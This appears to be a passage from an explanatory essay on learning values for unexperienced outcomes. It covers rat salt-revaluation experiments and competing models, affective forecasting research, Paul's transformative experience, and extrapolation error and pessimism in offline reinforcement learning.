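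The prediction may be simple. Ivan Pavlov suggested that a learned cue activates some of the same brain areas as the thing it predicts, so the salt lever might partly activate the areas that respond to the taste of salt. The animal still distinguishes the cue from what it predicts. When a hungry rat has learned that another rat's arrival means food, it greets and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it. Dayan and Berridge also point to a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still changed their response to a learned cue when they needed salt. By contrast, the rats in the sensory preconditioning experiments needed their orbitofrontal cortex to infer that a cue would lead to food. Revaluing salt may therefore require much simpler processing than planning does.

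Hunger also changes how rats respond to cues, so the effect is not limited to salt. In one experiment, a cue for sugar increased dopamine release in hungry rats and prompted them to press a lever. Both effects weakened when the rats were full, although they had never eaten the foods in the experiment while full.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that instrumental actions, unlike Pavlovian responses, depend on remembered pleasure. A rat that has never enjoyed sugar water while thirsty has no such memory. Dopamine-blocking drugs support this distinction because they weaken the pull of Pavlovian cues but leave incentive learning intact.

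Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed another explanation in 2005. A rat might predict an outcome's new value but be unsure of that prediction because its bodily state is unfamiliar. A habit based on the old value would then control the rat's behavior until tasting the outcome reduced the uncertainty. Pavlovian predictions could be more certain because the rat does not also have to estimate whether its own action will work. Dayan and Berridge do not choose between these explanations.

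A finding from Balleine's early work complicates a simple division between cues and actions. His rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that trained while hungry, and had never eaten the food while full, kept pressing the lever when they were full but rarely opened the flap. Both are actions with consequences, yet only lever pressing required incentive learning to adjust to fullness. A supporter of Dayan and Berridge could reply that the flap smelled of food, which would make approaching it a Pavlovian response.

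### Predictions with a short range

Byrnes proposed in 2024 that whether innate circuits can judge an outcome in advance depends mainly on how soon it will follow. He suggests that the brain learns from experience to make many narrow predictions about the body, such as "a salty taste is about to arrive", and sends them to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of these evolved circuits works like a rule that makes the animal want to continue if sodium is low and a salty taste is coming.

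Alongside these narrow predictions, the brain learns a general estimate of how well things will turn out, which corresponds to learned value. Byrnes argues that the general estimate can cover outcomes far in the future, whereas a narrow prediction fades within seconds or when other events intervene. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. But a rat that pressed a lever for food still had to walk to the food tray, open the flap and start eating. When it pressed the lever, its innate circuits would have received little sign that food was coming, so its behavior depended on a general estimate it had learned before its condition changed.

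This would explain why Balleine's full rats pressed the lever but stopped at the flap. It also fits an experience Dickinson described from a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, the thought of watermelon at first activated only his still-favorable general estimate, and the fruit in front of him then activated the narrow prediction of sickness.

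Byrnes developed the account to fit known results, so these successes are weaker evidence than correct predictions would be. In 2026 he also conceded that he had oversimplified. Once Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, just thinking about eating it, even from far away, would probably have turned his stomach. At least in humans, some predictions about the body seem to have a longer range.

### A separate value for each need

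Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, showed that a small change to temporal-difference learning can reproduce the salt result without a model of what follows what. Their model, which they first released as a preprint in 2022, keeps a separate learned value for each type of reward, such as food, water and salt. Each of these values has its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

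Here i is the type of reward, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The learner combines the separate values only when it needs to choose:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Each weight m represents how much the body currently needs that type of reward, and it can be negative. Millidge and colleagues suggest the weight could be proportional to the gap between the body's ideal level and its current one.

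Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a rat's level is 11, so its weight for salt is 10 − 11 = −1. Training has taught it to expect 5 units of salt after the salt lever. The lever's value is −1 × 5 = −5, so the rat avoids it. If the sodium level falls to 8, the weight becomes 2 and the lever's value rises to 10. The rat has not tasted any salt or changed any stored value. The sugar lever keeps its old value because its weight has not changed.

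In the researchers' simulation, this model approached the salt lever immediately after sodium loss, while standard temporal-difference learning kept avoiding it. The simulation shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce this behavior, but the result depends on the researchers' assumption that rats have a hardwired salt value.

Some evidence suggests that brains separate rewards by type. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine cells from a monkey that received juice or banana. In seven cells, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. Most cells seemed to respond to a mixture of types, but the researchers show that the brain could still learn the separate values from mixed responses. They describe the test as preliminary because all the cells came from one animal.

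Unlike standard learning, which makes revaluation too hard, the model makes it too easy. Temporal-difference learning passes value back from food to the lever that earns it, so a change in the weight for food should immediately change how much a rat presses. But Dickinson and Balleine's rats did not adjust until they had eaten. Letting the separate values fade quickly with distance from the reward could fix this. Millidge and colleagues allow it by giving each type its own discount factor. Over five steps, a discount factor of 0.9 preserves 59% of a reward's value, while a factor of 0.5 preserves only 3%. With steep discounting, the model would behave much as Byrnes expects.

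The model is also limited to combinations of the reward types it started with. An alternative, the successor representation, stores how often each situation leads to every other, so it can calculate new values after any change in the reward function. But it needs more memory. In a simulated room with 36 locations and three types of reward, it stored 1,296 numbers, while the model with separate values stored 108.

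### What the rats did not have to learn

In all three explanations, the salt-deprived rats had learned to expect salt after the lever, but they did not have to learn that salt is good for an animal low on sodium, because innate circuitry supplied that judgment. Similarly, AlphaZero could apply the rules of chess to a checkmate it had never reached.

The argument about unreached outcomes therefore needs a restriction when applied to animals. Its first step assumes a learner that changes its values only in response to rewards it has received. Rats do not learn only in this way, since the value of the salt lever changed without a new reward. Two rats with identical experiences and rewards would still behave differently on the day of the test if only one had a circuit that makes salt attractive when sodium is low. That difference would come from natural selection, because many animals in earlier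 generations presumably died or failed to breed when they did not seek the salt they needed.

Byrnes suggests that the rats may have had some relevant experience. They may have been slightly low on sodium at times while growing up, and their food must have contained a little salt, so they could have learned that salty food is good at such times and generalized from that. The results with weak sugar water make this explanation worth checking. But an innate response to salt is more likely, because the rats would have had to generalize from faintly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them at least 50 times, and thirsty rats failed to generalize from plain water to strong sugar water.

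Even so, the circuit can judge only what the animal's brain can predict. The rats had tasted the salt solution many times, though never while low on sodium. If they had never tasted salt after the lever, they would have had no reason to expect it, and the circuit would have had nothing to evaluate. Likewise, the diner's innate reactions can judge the Ethiopian restaurant only by the taste she expects.

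The circuit also needs a detector for the property that matters, and the diner has none for the lead in the noodle bar's broth. Even when there is a detector, it can be wrong. If a liquid tasted of salt but contained no sodium, the same circuit would presumably make a salt-deprived rat want it. The innate rule was useful because salty things usually contained sodium.

People, too, can revalue a cue without a new reward or punishment. In the experiments in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026), participants learned that a cue came before an electric shock. The researchers later signaled that strong shocks would return, either by telling the participants or by reattaching the electrode. The participants' startle reflexes and sweating increased immediately, before another shock. Their reactions to a safe cue also increased, so part of the change was probably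 general alarm. The participants had already experienced the shock as unpleasant, though, whereas the rats had never experienced strong salt as pleasant.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The salt experiment paired a cue with an immediate outcome, while the incentive-learning experiments paired an action with a delayed one. Researchers could separate these factors by testing all four combinations with the same salt solution. The table shows what each explanation predicts for rats that become low on sodium and have not tasted the salt again. The last column assumes that separate values fade slowly with distance.

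| What the rats learned | Dayan and Berridge | Byrnes | Millidge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue comes just before salt | Immediate change | Immediate change | Immediate change |
| A cue comes half a minute before salt | Uncertain | Little or no change | Immediate change |
| An action puts salt in the mouth at once | No change | Immediate change | Immediate change |
| An action gives access to salt after a walk | No change | Little or no change | Immediate change |

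The most informative case is an action that delivers salt at once, because Dayan and Berridge's distinction and Byrnes's short range lead to opposite predictions. But a rat might press a lever simply because the lever attracts it, and this Pavlovian response would look like an instrumental one. The researchers could avoid this problem by using a single handle that delivers salt when pushed left and sugar when pushed right. Attraction to the handle would not favor either direction, so a sudden preference for pushing left would show that the value of the action had changed.

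Another experiment could test whether the judgment is innate. Researchers could raise one group of rats on a diet that kept their sodium from ever falling, and give another group mild shortages followed by slightly salty food. If the rats in the original experiment had generalized from early life, the second group should be much quicker than the first to approach the salt lever. If both groups approached it equally quickly, generalization would be an unlikely explanation.

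Researchers could test the limit on innate evaluation with a need for which rats have no built-in circuit. Suppose they teach healthy rats that a lever comes before an almond-flavored liquid containing a medicine, then give the rats an illness that the medicine would cure. Since nothing in the rats' evolution linked the taste of almonds to that illness, the lever should not become attractive until the rats have drunk the liquid while ill and felt better.

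## How well do imagination and other people's reports predict a new experience?

The almond-flavored medicine should not attract the ill rats until they have drunk it and felt better. A person with the same illness could want it as soon as a doctor told her it works, or after imagining being well again. Either way, she would value an experience before it had brought her any reward. Psychologists have measured how closely such values match what people later feel.

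### Imagining how it will feel

An **affective forecast** is a prediction of one's own future feelings. Researchers test these forecasts by asking people how they would feel after an event, then comparing the answers with the feelings people report once it has happened.

People can usually predict whether an experience will feel good or bad. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (2020) notes that they can generally tell in advance whether eating sushi will be pleasant or disgusting. They are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a romance ended, as did professors predicting how they would feel five years after being denied tenure. Researchers call this tendency to expect too large an effect the **impact bias**.

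In an experiment that Gilbert, Wilson and others published in 1998, some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the whole article, answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then rated their feelings. The readers felt less bad than the forecasters expected to feel. Levine, Lench and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and got the same result. On a nine-point scale of how bad people felt, the forecasters' average prediction was 4.92 and the readers' average rating was 3.41.

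People mispredict how an experience will feel partly because they think too much about the event and too little about everything around it. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) gives the example of someone who looks forward to a sunset on the beach and forgets the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. In a 2000 study, Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how often they would think about the game. When fans first wrote down how they would spend their time in the following days, their forecasts improved but were still too extreme. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to what has happened.

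Experience only partly corrects these errors. According to *Time heals all wounds?* (2023), people overestimate their feelings even when similar events in the past affected them less than they had predicted. Extreme cases come to mind most easily, so people give them too much weight. Five experiments published in 2010 found that people also tend to misremember their forecasts as roughly matching what they went on to feel. Suppose the diner expects a reward of 9 from a birthday dinner and gets 6. The prediction error of −3 should lower her expectations for next year, but if she now believes she expected 6, she sees no error to learn from.

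### Did people misunderstand the question?

Suppose researchers ask the diner to imagine that the noodle bar has closed, and then ask how happy she will feel in general. She may think they are asking how she will feel about the closure. A month after it closes, they ask how happy she is these days, without mentioning the noodle bar, and she considers her whole life. Her answers would differ even if she had predicted her sadness about the closure perfectly.

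Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that this confusion explains part of the impact bias. Before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Among the 394 students with a clear preference, Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and John McCain's supporters about 3. The predictions were almost the same whether the question was about happiness "in general" or happiness about the result.

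After Obama won, students who rated their happiness in general gave more moderate answers than they had predicted. Those who rated their happiness about the result came much closer to their forecasts, and Obama's supporters were even slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. The 0.89 is high partly because it combines two groups of voters who felt very differently. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

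The researchers then tried to remove the confusion. Students predicted how happy they would be in the week after receiving an exam grade. Half of them first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected, and the table shows their results.

| Question | Predicted happiness | Later happiness |
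|---|---|---|
| In general, asked in the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| In general, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| About the grade itself | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the average error by two-thirds, from 1.94 to 0.63. Predictions of feelings about the grade showed no significant average error. But individual predictions can be far off even when the average is accurate, and the correlation between predicted and later feelings about the grade was only 0.31. Levine and her colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam.

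The paper that reported the exam study also combined the results of 84 earlier studies and found that people overestimated their feelings most when they reported how they felt in general after a delay. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and averaged across conditions designed to have opposite effects. They also suggested that the extra questions in the exam study might have made students think about more than the exam.

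Levine and colleagues answered that the extra questions mentioned only the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about their grade as much as the other students did. The two sides still disagreed widely about the size of the error when people report their feelings about an event soon after it. Levine's group put the average overestimate at about zero, and Wilson and Gilbert put it at half a standard deviation, but this disagreement concerned only seven studies. By both sides' figures, the error was larger when people reported their general feelings after a delay.

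The repeat of the newspaper experiment added two groups. One group rated their feelings immediately after reading the article and averaged 4.33, which did not differ significantly from the forecast of 4.92. The other watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating theirs and averaged 2.93. The forecasters were roughly right about how people would feel just after reading the article, but the feeling faded within minutes.

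If learned value is an estimate of total reward, a forecast can be right about an experience's intensity but badly wrong about its value because it misjudges the duration. Suppose a woman expects to be 4 points less happy than usual each day for 60 days after a break-up, but the drop lasts only 10 days. She predicted the intensity correctly, but expected a total loss of 240 points instead of 40. She might stay in an unhappy relationship because of that mistake.

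Levine and her colleagues object to treating average mood as the only standard. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, so their average mood may be about the same as before the death. No one would conclude from this that parents can stop worrying about their children being hit by cars. The objection is sound, and it shows that people can reasonably care about more than the sum of their feelings.

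Later work has led to a more cautious general conclusion. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) describes the findings as inconsistent, because people sometimes underestimate their feelings and sometimes predict them accurately. The evidence still supports distrusting people's predictions of how much a single event will change their lives as a whole.

### Asking someone who has been there

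In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues compared imagining an experience with relying on someone else's report of it. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, based either on the man's photograph and profile or on a report of how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so they all knew the same things before the date.

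Women who started with another woman's report made prediction errors about half as large as those who started with the man's profile. The comparison used 25 of the 33 women, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to read. Flattering profiles probably don't explain the difference, since women generally enjoyed the dates more than they had predicted.

In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to assign them to one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one student had felt after being assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then told all 88 that they belonged to that type. Predictions based on the other student's reaction were 63% closer to what people felt than predictions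 based on the descriptions.

Three-quarters of the women wrongly thought the profile would have given them a better forecast than the report, and a separate group of 63 students made the same mistake about the personality types. People may therefore ignore the more useful kind of evidence even when it is easy to get.

Both experiments used short experiences, and the reports came from fellow students. A report should help less when tastes differ more. Suppose restaurants vary in quality in ways that everyone notices, with a variance of S, and people's enjoyment of the same restaurant varies around that quality with a variance of T. If the diner hears one honest report, the best way to use it is

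new estimate = old estimate + k × (report − old estimate), where k = S/(S + T)

This is like the update rule for learned values, except that a stranger's reward replaces the diner's own and k replaces the learning rate. Suppose she values the Ethiopian restaurant at 2, and a stranger reports a 9. If S is 3 and T is 1, people mostly agree, so k is 0.75 and her estimate rises to 7.25. If S is 1 and T is 3, k is 0.25 and it rises only to 3.75.

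With n independent reports, she can use their average and replace T in the formula with T/n. When S is 1 and T is 3, thirty reports raise k from 0.25 to about 0.91. She then knows fairly well how much people in general enjoy the restaurant, but her own enjoyment still varies around that average with a variance of 3. She cannot learn from more strangers' reports how her tastes differ from theirs. A friend with similar tastes might help, although Gilbert, Wilson and others published evidence in 2015 that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

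To choose a sensible k, the diner needs to know how well other people's reports predict her own rewards. She can learn this by comparing past recommendations with the meals that followed, so her own rewards still matter indirectly. But she has to assume that recommendations work as well for the Ethiopian restaurant as they did elsewhere. This assumption fails if the stranger is the owner's cousin and recommends the restaurant dishonestly. It can also fail when people are honest, because the hot stove effect can leave them with too low an opinion of a restaurant.

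Within these limits, a neighbor who shares the diner's tastes can tell her which of the two towns she lives in, which she could not learn from her own rewards. Reports can also cover outcomes that nobody can safely try, as when people who saw someone die from eating a mushroom warn everyone else.

### Learning danger from instructions and from others

People also react physically to dangers they have only heard about or seen happen to others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* (Cameron, Schlund and Dymond, 2015) describes an earlier study by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps that compared three ways of learning that a picture of an angry face meant an electric shock. Some participants received the shocks, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told that shocks would come. All three groups later showed similar changes in skin conductance,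 a measure of sweating, when they saw the face. In another experiment, five of six monkeys that had no fear of snakes became afraid after watching their parents react to snakes.

Cameron and her colleagues asked whether avoidance learned from others also spreads to similar things. They showed participants a large and a small gray circle, one of which always came before a shock. The large circle was the dangerous one for half of the participants, and the small circle was for the rest. Participants learned about the danger firsthand, so the experiment tested only how they learned to avoid it.

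One group of 25 people then heard that clicking on the dangerous circle whenever a black border appeared would cancel the shock, and practiced doing so. The other group, also 25 people, did not practice but watched a four-minute film of a man who clicked in time to cancel the shock. Both groups then saw the original circles and three of intermediate sizes, with no further shocks. The table shows how often they clicked when clicking was possible.

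| Circle | Group with instructions | Group that watched the film |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 30% |
| Most like the safe circle | 30% | 44% |
| Halfway | 40% | 46% |
| Most like the dangerous circle | 60% | 64% |
| Dangerous | 62% | 72% |

Both groups clicked on the circle most like the dangerous one almost as often as on the dangerous circle, although neither group had ever received a shock after the similar circle. The groups did not differ significantly, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no difference. After three unexpected shocks, a second round of tests gave broadly similar results.

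Like the players in the shock game with spiky shapes, these participants may have both confused neighboring circles and transferred value between them. The researchers did not check how well participants could tell the circles apart. Clicking also had no penalty, which may be why participants so often clicked on the safe circle. Skin conductance did not differ reliably between circles, so the evidence that avoidance spread comes from clicks and from ratings of how likely a shock was.

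A warning can create the same problem as a painful experience. Someone who hears that one dog bites may keep avoiding friendly dogs that look like it. But watching others can also reduce avoidance. In a 2011 study described by Cameron and her colleagues, children watched films of other children approaching a box that supposedly contained an animal. The positive films made the viewers less inclined to avoid both that animal and another animal. Adults caught in a learning trap also sometimes escaped after watching someone else approach what they had been avoiding.

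How much people learn from watching others depends on whom they watch. In 2015, Armita Golkar and colleagues reported that people learned both fear and safety better from a demonstrator of their own racial group. Sharing a race doesn't make another person's reaction to an electric shock a better guide to one's own. People seem to judge similarity by visible features, which may have little to do with whether the other person's experience will match theirs.

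### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what some experiences will be like for them until they have them, even if others describe them honestly. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent Asian fruit, can read about it and hear from people who love it but still won't know how it tastes. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, and she calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. She argues that having a first child is often both.

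Paul's argument starts from the way people are supposed to make important choices. A woman deciding whether to have a child imagines her life with one and without one, puts a value on each, and chooses the better. But if she can learn what having a child is like only by having one, she can't value that life by imagining it. And if having a child would also change what she cares about, it is unclear whether she should decide by the values she holds before the birth or those she would hold after it. Paul concludes that the woman can't choose rationally in this way. She could still choose on other grounds, such as a sense of duty.

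The two parts of the argument raise different problems. Not knowing what durian tastes like is much like not knowing how dinner at the Ethiopian restaurant would be, and one bite would be enough to find out. A change in values is a harder problem because it changes the standard that makes an estimate right or wrong. The invented numbers below show how a woman might rate both lives before and after becoming a parent.

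| Standard | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 6 | 3 |
| The values she would have as a parent | 2 | 9 |

If she has no child, she keeps her present values and is glad of her choice, but she is also glad if she has one. More information about either life would not settle which she should choose, because in this example she already knows all four numbers in the table.

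Several philosophers have replied that people can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul accepts this for some cases, such as being eaten by a shark, which people know would be bad without having experienced it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that the same is true of having children, because people can estimate its value from other evidence, such as what parents say. The dating experiment gives this reply some support, since the women who knew only another woman's rating made better forecasts even though they knew less about the man.

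Paul objects that a woman who relies on what happens to most people is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Dougherty and his colleagues could fairly answer that accuracy matters more to her than where her estimate came from. A more serious problem with testimony is that parents who report a 9 are judging by values that parenthood may have given them. Many of them also wanted children beforehand, so their reports may be a poor guide for someone who doesn't.

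Elizabeth Harman showed in 2009 that being glad of a choice afterward does not by itself make it the right choice. A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be sincerely glad that she did not wait. Waiting could still have been better for her, and if she had waited, she would probably have been glad of that too.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives a more formal reply, arguing that a person should combine the values of her present, past and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose the woman in the table gives a weight of w to the values she would have as a parent and 1 − w to her present ones. Life without a child is then worth 6 − 4w, and life with a child is worth 3 + 6w, so she should have a child if w is more than 0.3. This calculation assumes that both sets of values are measured on the same scale, and she cannot learn from testimony or experience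 what w should be.

Paul's own answer is that people can choose an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. A woman might reasonably want to become a parent for this reason, even if she cannot predict whether she will enjoy it. This resembles the novelty bonus that sent the diner back to the curry house, but that bonus was useful because the diner could stop going if the food was bad. A parent cannot return to her old life in the same way. For Paul, the discovery has to be worth having in itself, and the woman must still weigh its value against the risk of a life she would regret.

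## Why do AI value estimates fail for actions missing from their data?

In **offline reinforcement learning**, a program must learn how to act from a fixed record of past actions and the rewards that followed, without trying anything itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among the possible uses of this method. Patients, students and customers are hard to simulate accurately, and a program that experimented on them could do harm.

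Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards, is the closest technical match to the argument about unreached outcomes. The record may contain millions of accurate rewards, but the program can never add to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the task as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody took. It adds that if the record contains no examples of a highly rewarding situation, the program may be unable to discover it.

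### How one guess spreads

Suppose the diner gives a program a record of 45 Fridays, each starting at the same bus stop. On 25 of them she walked to a pizzeria. On the other 20 she took the bus to the square, where she ate at the noodle bar 16 times and at a sandwich bar 4 times. The square also has an Ethiopian restaurant, where she has never eaten. Dinner there would bring a reward of 3, but the program generalizes from other restaurants and values it at 10.

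The program uses Q-learning, so it moves the value of each recorded action toward

r + γ max Q(s′, b)

The bus ride brings a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The table shows where the values settle.

| Place and action | Times in the record | Program's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square: noodle bar | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Square: sandwich bar | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Square: Ethiopian restaurant | 0 | 10 | 3 |
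| Bus stop: bus to the square | 20 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Bus stop: walk to the pizzeria | 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The maximum covers every action the diner could take in the square, including actions she has never tried. The guess of 10 is the largest value, so the update uses it to calculate the value of the bus ride. The program gets that value wrong even though it has 20 accurate examples of the ride. The error then moves back another step. Walking from home to the bus stop should be worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, but the program values it at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

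The program therefore sends her to the Ethiopian restaurant, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the bus stop, when she could have had 7.5 at the pizzeria. Going through the record again will not help, because the 45 Fridays contain no information about the Ethiopian restaurant.

This can happen even if the program's guesses are right on average. Suppose the square has ten untried restaurants, each with a true value of 6, and each guess is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The chance that at least one guess is 9, which beats the noodle bar's 8, is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A robot that can set each joint to any angle has far more than ten untried actions.

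Shared weights can make the error grow without limit. Suppose they keep the guess for the Ethiopian restaurant at 1.2 times the value of the bus ride, and each update sets the bus ride's value to its target. Every update then multiplies that value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 updates, it is about 2,200 times its starting value, even though the recorded rewards have not changed.

### Identical data, different results

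Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named these unrealistic values **extrapolation error** in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They used a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn to hop to show how badly the error affected a leading algorithm of the time.

In one test, two programs trained side by side for a million steps. They used the same algorithm and data but started with different weights, and only one chose the robot's actions. The other did worse in every trial. Its value estimates grew out of control, while those of the program choosing the actions stayed stable.

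Better data did not solve the problem. A program that learned from a million steps by a trained expert soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, because it overvalued them, and it failed to learn the task. Data with highly random actions, which the researchers had intended to cover many situations, also led to unstable values and poor performance. But the same algorithm did learn two much simpler tasks from only 5,000 random steps, because those tasks had so few situations and actions that random behavior covered them well enough.

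Fujimoto and his colleagues also proved that Q-learning with a lookup table, trained on a fixed record, converges to the correct values for a different world. In that world, any action missing from the record ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial value. Watkins and Dayan's card game gives an untried action the same value.

Copying errors backward explains only part of the failure. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the side-by-side test on 57 Atari games. After long training, the active and passive programs rated different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive program greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

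The researchers then had the passive program calculate its updates using the active program's values instead of its own. It stopped overestimating relative to the active program, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. They concluded that backward copying worsens the failure but is not its root cause. They thought a more important cause was how neural networks generalize from data in which some actions are rare. Consistent with this, the passive program's scores came closer to the active program's when the active program took more random actions and so recorded more of the alternatives.

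A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how a program can fail even if it values every recorded action correctly. In state 1, action B earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action A earns nothing and leads back to state 1. The record contains only these two steps, which are the best possible behavior. With only one example of each action, a method that values actions from similar examples gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, B is worth 5.26 and A is worth 4.74. These values are correct for the recorded steps, but they make the program choose B in state 2 as well, where B earns nothing.

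### Lowering the values of unseen actions

*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem offline methods try to overcome. Most of these methods keep the program's behavior close to the data, keep unseen actions out of the updates, or lower the estimated values of unseen actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the program to actions similar to those in its data. They trained an extra network to suggest such actions, and the program slightly adjusted the suggestions and chose the one with the highest estimated value. In every task, this method matched or beat the controller that produced the data. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest of the time. The program did much better than this expert, so it was not merely imitating it.

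Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the values instead. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty pushes down the values of actions the program currently favors and pushes up the values of actions in the record. In a lookup table, each update moves the value of a recorded action to

target − α(μ/β − 1)

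Here μ is how often the program would choose the action in that state, β is how often the action appears in the record for that state, and α now sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1 and the program would choose an action half the time, but the action makes up only a tenth of the record, then μ/β is 5 and the value drops by 4. If the two frequencies are equal, the value stays at the target. For an action missing from the record, β is 0 and no reward offsets the penalty, so training keeps lowering the value.

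Kumar and colleagues tested this on records of the hopping robot. They compared the total reward each program predicted for itself with the total it earned. One rival method trained several networks and used the lowest of their estimates. Another, BEAR, from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019), limited which actions the updates could use. The table shows predicted reward minus actual reward.

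| Source of the record | Conservative Q-learning | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre controller | −7 | +4 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| A mix of controllers | −11 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| A mediocre and an expert controller | −43 | +66 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

Only conservative Q-learning avoided overestimating its own performance in all three cases. Taking a cautious estimate from several networks helped much less, presumably because networks trained on the same data can make the same errors.

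The method often improved behavior too. A simulated two-legged walker learned from a record that combined random and expert movement. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, it scored 91.1 with conservative Q-learning and no more than 2.7 with any of the other methods. With 1% of the available data for the Atari game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 points and the better of two older methods scored 384. But its advantage was small on many records from a single controller, and with 10% of the data it scored lower than an older method on two of the five Atari games. The researchers proved that their estimates are cautious for lookup tables and some simpler networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks for later work.

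### How much the record must cover

Theorists call the general strategy **pessimism**. The program subtracts something from the value of a rarely tried action, which is the reverse of the novelty bonus that sent the diner back to the curry house.

Suppose the program subtracts 5/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the diner's record. The pizzeria drops from 7.5 to 6.5, the noodle bar from 8 to 6.75, and the sandwich bar from 5 to 2.5. The Ethiopian restaurant never appears in the record, so its penalty is infinite and the program rules it out. The bus ride is worth at most 0.9 × 6.75, or about 6.1, before its own penalty. The program therefore sends the diner to the pizzeria, which is the best plan her record supports.

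Jiang and Xie explain that if each reduced value is a reliable lower limit on the true value, a program that picks the highest limit can lose at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option. The pizzeria's limit is 1 below its true value, so the program's choice can be at most 1 worse than the pizzeria. Large errors about other options do not affect this guarantee as long as their limits do not exceed their true values.

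How much data a program needs depends on **data coverage**, which compares how often a plan would take each action with how often the record contains it. The largest ratio matters most. A plan to visit the pizzeria every Friday has a ratio of 45/25 = 1.8, and the same plan for the sandwich bar has a ratio of 45/4 = 11.25. In Jiang and Xie's results, the possible error grows with √(ratio / amount of data), so the sandwich plan needs about six times as much data for the same guarantee. For the Ethiopian restaurant the ratio is infinite, so no amount of similar data is enough.

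Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require good coverage of every plan the program might consider, which is often impossible. If a program chooses among three actions ten times, and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. Jiang and Xie point out that at least one plan must then have a ratio of 59,049 or more, however carefully someone designs the record. A pessimistic program needs good coverage only of the plan it is trying to match. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes the drawback of this weaker requirement. If the record covers just one way of behaving, the program can aim to do about as well as that behavior, but it has no guarantee of finding the best one.

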